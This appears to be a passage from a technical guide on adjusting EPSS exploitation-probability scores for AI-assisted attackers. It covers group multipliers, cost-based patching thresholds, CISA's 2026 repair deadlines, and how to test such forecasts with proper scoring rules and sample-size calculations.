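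News coverage makes this mistake more likely. After PHP2Shell, for example, a forecaster might easily create a group for flaws in web programming languages and count PHP2Shell as its first evidence, even though the event that suggested the group can't also test it.

Analysts should still look for new patterns. When they notice one, they can define the group that day, give its multiplier a strong prior centred on 1, such as (20, 20), and use only data from then on. If the true multiplier is 1.8 and the unadjusted forecasts for the group add up to ten exploited flaws a month, the estimate will reach about 1.3 after one month and 1.5 after three.

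### Keeping the multipliers up to date

Multipliers become outdated as attackers get better models and defenders respond. A team can give old evidence less weight by reducing both a and b by a fifth each month before adding the new counts. This leaves the current estimate unchanged but lets new data affect it more. After five months, a month's counts have about a third of their original weight. Capability test results have changed so fast that it would be hard to justify giving old counts much more weight than this.

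A new version of EPSS requires a larger correction to avoid double counting. Suppose the sum of the scores for the same CVEs in the hard but valuable group rises from 10 to 14 on the day of the release, a factor of 1.4. Dividing the old multiplier of 1.83 by 1.4 gives 1.31, which keeps the predicted number of exploited flaws at about 18.

The Gamma distribution's parameters change from (22, 12) to (22, 16.8). The new version may also have changed which CVEs within the group score highest, so the old evidence should get less weight. Halving both parameters, to (11, 8.4), keeps the multiplier at 1.31 but lets the first months of counts under the new version change it more. If the sum had instead risen from 10 to 18, the multiplier would be about 1.02, and the group would no longer need an adjustment.

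## Putting adjusted scores to use and testing them

An adjusted score can change which flaws a team patches, how soon it patches them, and how much loss a company budgets for. A team that patches a set number of flaws each week, for example, needs only the order of the scores, while a loss estimate depends on their sum.

### One set of scores, four decisions

Suppose EPSS gives three CVEs a score of 5% each, one from each group in the previous section's invented example. The adjusted scores are 5.3% for the flaw with a public exploit, 9.0% for the hard but valuable target, and 2.7% for the latent flaw found by scanning.

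A team with time for only one fix this week should choose the 9.0% flaw. Doubling the hazard for all three flaws would have left them tied at 9.75%.

A team that patches everything above 0.08 also picks only the 9.0% flaw, whereas the uniform doubling would put all three in its queue.

For a repair deadline, the team can limit the chance that an attack comes before the fix. If the limit is 2% and the hazard is constant, the deadline in days is

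30 × ln(0.98) ÷ ln(1 − p)

This gives a deadline of about 12 days for all three flaws at their original score. The adjusted scores give 11 days for the flaw with a public exploit, 6 for the hard but valuable target and 22 for the latent flaw. These deadlines are too long for newly published flaws, because more of their risk falls in the first days.

For a loss estimate, suppose a company has 400 open CVEs that all score 0.05, of which 60 have public exploits, 40 are hard but valuable, and 300 are latent. The original scores predict that attackers will exploit 20 of them somewhere in the next 30 days. The adjusted scores predict about 15, and a uniform doubling predicts 39. If each exploited flaw costs this company $5,000 on average, the estimated monthly loss is $100,000 with the original scores, $74,000 with the adjusted scores, and $195,000 with the uniform doubling.

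FIRST's *Frequently Asked Questions* suggests combining scores to estimate the chance that attackers will exploit at least one flaw on a laptop or in a whole office. Whether the attacks are independent affects that estimate but not the expected loss, although clustered attacks make a very bad month more likely.

### The 0.088 threshold

Many teams want a ready-made EPSS threshold, and 0.088 is a popular choice. It comes from *Vulnerability Management Chaining*, a 2025 study by Shimizu and Hashimoto. Their rule selects a CVE with a CVSS score of at least 7 if CISA lists it or its EPSS score is at least 0.088. They tested it on 28,377 CVEs published between April 2022 and April 2023. Security vendors had reported 90 of these as exploited.

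| Rule | Exploited flaws covered | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS of 7 or more | 81 of 90 (90.0%) | 0.5% |
| CISA's catalog only | 78 of 90 (86.7%) | 74.3% |
| EPSS of 0.088 or more | 44 of 90 (48.9%) | 4.9% |
| Combined rule | 77 of 90 (85.6%) | 9.1% |

The combined rule was 18 times as efficient as CVSS alone and cut the urgent list from 16,182 flaws to about 850. But most of its coverage came from CISA's catalog. Adding EPSS caught seven more exploited flaws, and the CVSS filter then removed eight, so the catalog alone covered one more exploited flaw than the combined rule, with only about 105 flaws on its list.

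The test also used hindsight. Shimizu and Hashimoto took both the catalog and the EPSS scores from 30 April 2023, the last day of the study period, when many of the attacks had already happened. The results therefore don't show how many of the 90 flaws a team would have caught in time.

The study describes 0.088 as the threshold that best balanced efficiency and coverage in earlier EPSS research, but Jacobs and colleagues found that 0.36 gave the best balance for version 3. In their data, a threshold of 0.088 covered 82.0% of exploited flaws and CVSS scores of 7 or more covered 82.1%, so 0.088 may originally have been chosen to match the coverage of CVSS.

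The engineer Nik Kale recommends the same threshold in a 2026 guest post on VentureBeat, with a 24-hour deadline for every flaw above it. The study had suggested a deadline of two to four weeks, and only for flaws with a CVSS score of at least 7. Kale still quotes the study's 85.6% coverage for his rule.

A threshold tuned on version 3 may select different flaws today. When version 5 came out, one flaw's score fell from 4.84% to 1.06%, according to cvelogic's *CVE-2026-9513*. A team with a 2% threshold would have dropped that flaw, whether or not attackers had changed their plans.

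### Setting a threshold from costs

Risk Based Prioritization's *EPSS Thresholds*, a community guide, notes that FIRST can't prescribe a threshold for a particular organization. A team can calculate its own from two amounts. C is the extra cost of patching now instead of in the next routine cycle, including any downtime. L is the organization's expected loss if attackers exploit the flaw somewhere and it hasn't patched. Urgent patching is worthwhile if p × L is greater than C, so the threshold is

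C ÷ L

The table uses invented figures, with C at $2,000 and a break-in costing $500,000.

| System | Chance that exploitation somewhere leads to a break-in here | L | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet-facing server | 20% | $100,000 | 0.02 |
| Office system behind a firewall | 5% | $25,000 | 0.08 |
| Isolated internal server | 0.5% | $2,500 | 0.80 |

The flaw at 9.0% needs urgent patching on the first two systems, while the flaws at 5.3% and 2.7% need it only on the internet-facing server. A single threshold for the whole company would be wrong for most of its machines.

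The width of the interval around an adjusted score doesn't affect this calculation, because the expected loss depends only on the average.

AI can change the threshold without changing the score. The threshold falls if attackers use AI to hit more organizations with each exploit, which raises L, or if AI makes patches cheaper to test, which lowers C. But a team shouldn't double its scores and also halve its threshold for the same reason, since that has roughly the effect of quadrupling the scores.

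### Shorter repair deadlines in 2026

CISA changed the repair deadlines for US federal agencies on 10 June 2026. Its new directive, BOD 26-04, replaces a system that typically gave agencies two to three weeks to fix a newly listed flaw. The deadline now depends on whether the system is exposed to the internet, whether the flaw is in CISA's catalog, whether attackers can automate the whole attack, and whether the attack gives them total or partial control. The deadlines below come from CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*.

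| Exposed | Automatable | Control gained | Not in catalog | In catalog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days | 3 days* |
| Yes | Yes | Partial | 14 days | 3 days |
| Yes | No | Total | 14 days | 3 days* |
| Yes | No | Partial | 60 days | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Total | 60 days | 3 days* |
| No | Yes | Partial | 60 days | 14 days |
| No | No | Total | Next upgrade | 14 days |
| No | No | Partial | Next upgrade | 14 days |

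An asterisk means that the agency must also check whether attackers have already broken in. EPSS isn't one of the four questions.

CISA warns in *BOD 26-04* (2026) that attackers' use of AI "may further narrow the time defenders have to react" after a patch comes out, but it doesn't say that the average flaw has become more likely to be attacked. CISA officials also pointed to the growing number of flaws being discovered and to slow patching, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. They cited Verizon's finding that organizations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalog in 2025, down from 38% the year before.

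The directive also gives agencies more time for many flaws. At one large agency that CISA analyzed, only 1% of flaws fell under the three-day deadline, while 60% could wait for the next system upgrade. Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's catalog, expects frequent three-day deadlines and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them. The law firm Wiley writes in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* that a three-day deadline assumes a patch or workaround already exists.

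Agencies must follow the new timelines from 7 December 2026. FedRAMP (2026), the program that certifies cloud services for federal use, set the same date for cloud providers. It requires providers to assume that attackers can automate an exploit unless they have evidence otherwise. In CISA's table, that assumption alone can cut the deadline for an exposed, unlisted flaw from 14 days to three.

Other governments also urged faster patching. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organizations to "update by default" and to patch immediately if attackers are exploiting a critical flaw, especially on internet-facing systems, according to Security Affairs' *AI speeds flaw discovery, forcing rapid updates, UK NCSC warns*. In its *Advisory on Risks associated with Frontier AI Models*, CSA Singapore told organizations to prepare but said there were no signs of misuse so far. The advisory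 is a sensible reason to prepare, but it provides no evidence for raising the forecast probability that a vulnerability will be exploited.

A shorter patching deadline can be right even if the EPSS score shouldn't change. Suppose attackers have a 10% chance of exploiting a flaw within 30 days, spread evenly over the month. A team that patches on day seven then has a 2.3% chance of being too late. Now suppose AI lets attackers work faster, so that half of this risk falls in the first three days. The 30-day score is still 10%, but the chance of an attack before day seven rises to 5.7%. To get back to 2.3%, the team has to patch within about a day and a half.

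Deadlines can also reflect the damage an attack could do or uncertainty about what is happening. CISA gave agencies three days to fix the PHP flaws in October, although it was unclear how widespread successful attacks were (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*).

### What the scores leave out

A multiplier cannot account for flaws that have no score, such as undisclosed flaws, flaws without a published CVE record, and flaws in a company's in-house software that never get a CVE.

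A loss estimate needs a separate line for zero-days. Google's data for 2026 include about 11 a month. A company that runs a fifth of the affected products, for example, would face about two of them a month. If each has a 1% chance of leading to a break-in at the company, zero-days add about two percentage points to its monthly risk. AI may raise this added risk even if every EPSS score is right.

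Most of the local context that EPSS lacks, such as which systems attackers can reach, belongs in L. The risk that a patch will break something, which Empirical Security also lists as missing from EPSS, belongs in C. CISA also treats exposure as a fact about the system when it sets deadlines, and an agency can get more time by taking a system off the internet, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*.

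The sensors' bias towards network attacks can also leave a score far too low. Risk Based Prioritization's *Applying EPSS to your environment* describes an Apple flaw, exploitable only with local access, that scored close to zero while CISA was warning of active exploitation. FIRST advises users to let evidence of exploitation override the score, and they should do the same with an adjusted score.

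### Freezing and scoring the forecasts

To test an adjustment, a team has to record its forecasts before it knows the outcome. On a chosen date, it saves the original score, the group and the adjusted score for every CVE in the test. The test includes CVEs the team expects nobody to attack but leaves out those already known to be exploited. For comparison, the team should also save scores with the same uplift applied to every CVE. FIRST keeps daily files of past scores that include the model version, but nobody else will have a record of the team's multipliers.

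A forecast frozen on 7 December 2026 covers the 30 days to 6 January 2027. If the team allows another 60 days for late reports, it does the count on 7 March. It should count attacks that took place within the 30 days, even if they were reported afterwards, and repeat the count later to see whether 60 days was enough. The frozen scores do not change if a new EPSS version comes out in the meantime.

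The Brier score, the average squared error, is one way to compare the forecasts. Another is the log score. It is −ln(p) for an exploited CVE and −ln(1 − p) for any other, so lower is better here too. Both are proper scoring rules, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. If the true probability is q, the expected Brier score for a forecast p is

q × (1 − p)² + (1 − q) × p² = (p − q)² + q × (1 − q)

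which is lowest when p equals q.

The log score is more sensitive than the Brier score to errors at low probabilities. Suppose 1,000 CVEs each score 0.01, the team doubles these scores to 0.02, and attackers exploit 20 of the CVEs, exactly matching the new scores. The doubling lowers the total squared error, which the Brier score averages, from 19.7 to 19.6, or 0.5%. It lowers the total log score from 102.0 to 98.0, or almost 4%. The Brier score of a large set therefore mostly reflects the few CVEs with high scores. However, the log score is infinite if an adjustment raises a probability to 1 and nobody exploits the flaw.

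For low scores, the improvement in the total log score from a multiplier m is approximately

O × ln(m) − (m − 1) × E

where E and O are again the predicted and actual numbers of exploited flaws. A doubling improves the forecast only if O is more than 1.44 times E. The next table applies this to an invented test month for the previous section's three groups, with multipliers of 1.06, 1.83 and 0.54.

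| Group | E | O | Ratio, original | Ratio, adjusted | Log-score improvement, adjusted | Log-score improvement, uniform doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public exploit | 30 | 31 | 1.03 | 0.97 | 0.0 | −8.5 |
| Hard but valuable | 10 | 16 | 1.60 | 0.87 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Latent, found by scanning | 20 | 12 | 0.60 | 1.11 | 1.8 | −11.7 |
| All | 60 | 59 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 3.2 | −19.1 |

The group ratios and the log score distinguish the adjusted scores from the original ones, but the overall observed-to-expected ratio does not. The log score improvement of 3.2 means the results were about 24 times as likely under the adjusted forecasts as under the original ones. The uniform doubling improved the forecasts for one group but was badly off for the other two.

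### How many exploited flaws a test needs

A small test will often miss a real change. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting the change if it exists (80% power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm. For counts that follow a Poisson distribution, the original scores must predict about

E = [1.40 ÷ (√m − 1)]²

exploited flaws. The 1.40 is half the sum of 1.96 and 0.84, the standard normal values for a two-sided 5% test and 80% power.

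| True change in the number exploited | Expected exploited flaws needed | CVEs needed at a 1% base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling | 12 | 1,200 |
| 50% rise | 39 | 3,900 |
| 25% rise | 141 | 14,100 |
| Fall by half | 23 | 2,300 |

With 12 exploited vulnerabilities expected, the team would conclude that the scores were too low if attackers exploited 20 or more. A count that high would occur about 2% of the time if the scores were accurate, and about 82% of the time if the true rate were twice as high.

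The required number of CVEs depends on the base rate. If attackers exploit only 0.56% of new CVEs within a month, as in VulnCheck's data for early 2026, detecting a 50% rise takes about 7,000 CVEs. If attacks come in clusters and the variance of the counts is three times what the Poisson distribution predicts, all these required numbers triple.

The industry publishes enough CVEs for such a test. Epoch AI's *Data on cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) listed 12,087 CVEs for November by the 21st. But a group with 5% of that number would have about 600 CVEs a month, and at a 1% base rate, about six would be expected to be exploited. Detecting a doubling of the exploitation rate would take two months, and detecting a 50% rise would take more than six months. A single company has far fewer CVEs on its own systems, so it should test its multipliers on all published CVEs in each group.

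### When to revise or withdraw an adjustment

A team should also decide in advance which events will make it reconsider a multiplier. The cut-offs here are suggestions, not an established standard.

| Event | What to do |
|---|---|
| Wide release of a more capable model, especially one that anyone can download | Re-estimate how many attackers have useful AI help and how often they get a working exploit |
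| Confirmed campaign in which attackers used AI to write or run exploits | Check which groups the exploited flaws belong to |
| A group's ratio drifts away from 1 | Re-estimate that group's multiplier |
| New EPSS version | Rescale every multiplier and restart the test |

A confirmed AI hacking campaign shouldn't automatically raise a multiplier, because the count of exploited flaws already includes the ones it used. If the campaign used only an undisclosed flaw, it belongs in the zero-day estimate.

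To detect drift, the team can check whether each group's count of exploited flaws is within the range expected from chance variation. The adjusted scores for the hard but valuable group predict about 18 exploited flaws, so if the scores are right, the count should be between 10 and 27 about 96% of the time. With ten groups, one will fall outside its range by chance every few months, so it is safer to revise a multiplier only after a group's count falls outside on the same side two rounds in a row.

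In its FAQ, FIRST promises at least two model updates a year, but new EPSS versions have come out much less often. Empirical Security's *EPSS Models* offers enterprise customers older versions alongside the newest, which helps them tell a change in the model from a change in attackers' behavior.

The team should withdraw an adjustment if it forecasts no better than the original scores. Suppose the team has doubled the hazard for a group and agreed to judge the result once the original scores have predicted 12 exploited flaws. The doubled and original scores would forecast equally well at 1.44 × 12, or 17.3, exploited flaws, so the team keeps the doubling if attackers exploited 18 or more and otherwise returns the multiplier to 1. If the risk hadn't changed, the team would wrongly keep the doubling about 6% of the time. If the risk had doubled, it would wrongly withdraw the adjustment about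 9% of the time. Clustering would make both errors more common.

If the multiplier changes from month to month, the team calculates each month's log-score improvement using the value it froze for that month, then adds up the improvements. If the total isn't positive, the team withdraws the adjustment. It can use the failed test to propose a new multiplier, but has to test the new one on later data.

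Multipliers below 1 need stricter treatment, because a wrongly lowered score can delay a patch that would have prevented a break-in. A team could record the lowered scores as trial forecasts and use them for patching decisions only after they have proved more accurate than the original scores. Withdrawing a multiplier doesn't automatically lengthen a repair deadline, since the deadline may depend on how fast attacks arrive, how much damage they would do, or a legal requirement.
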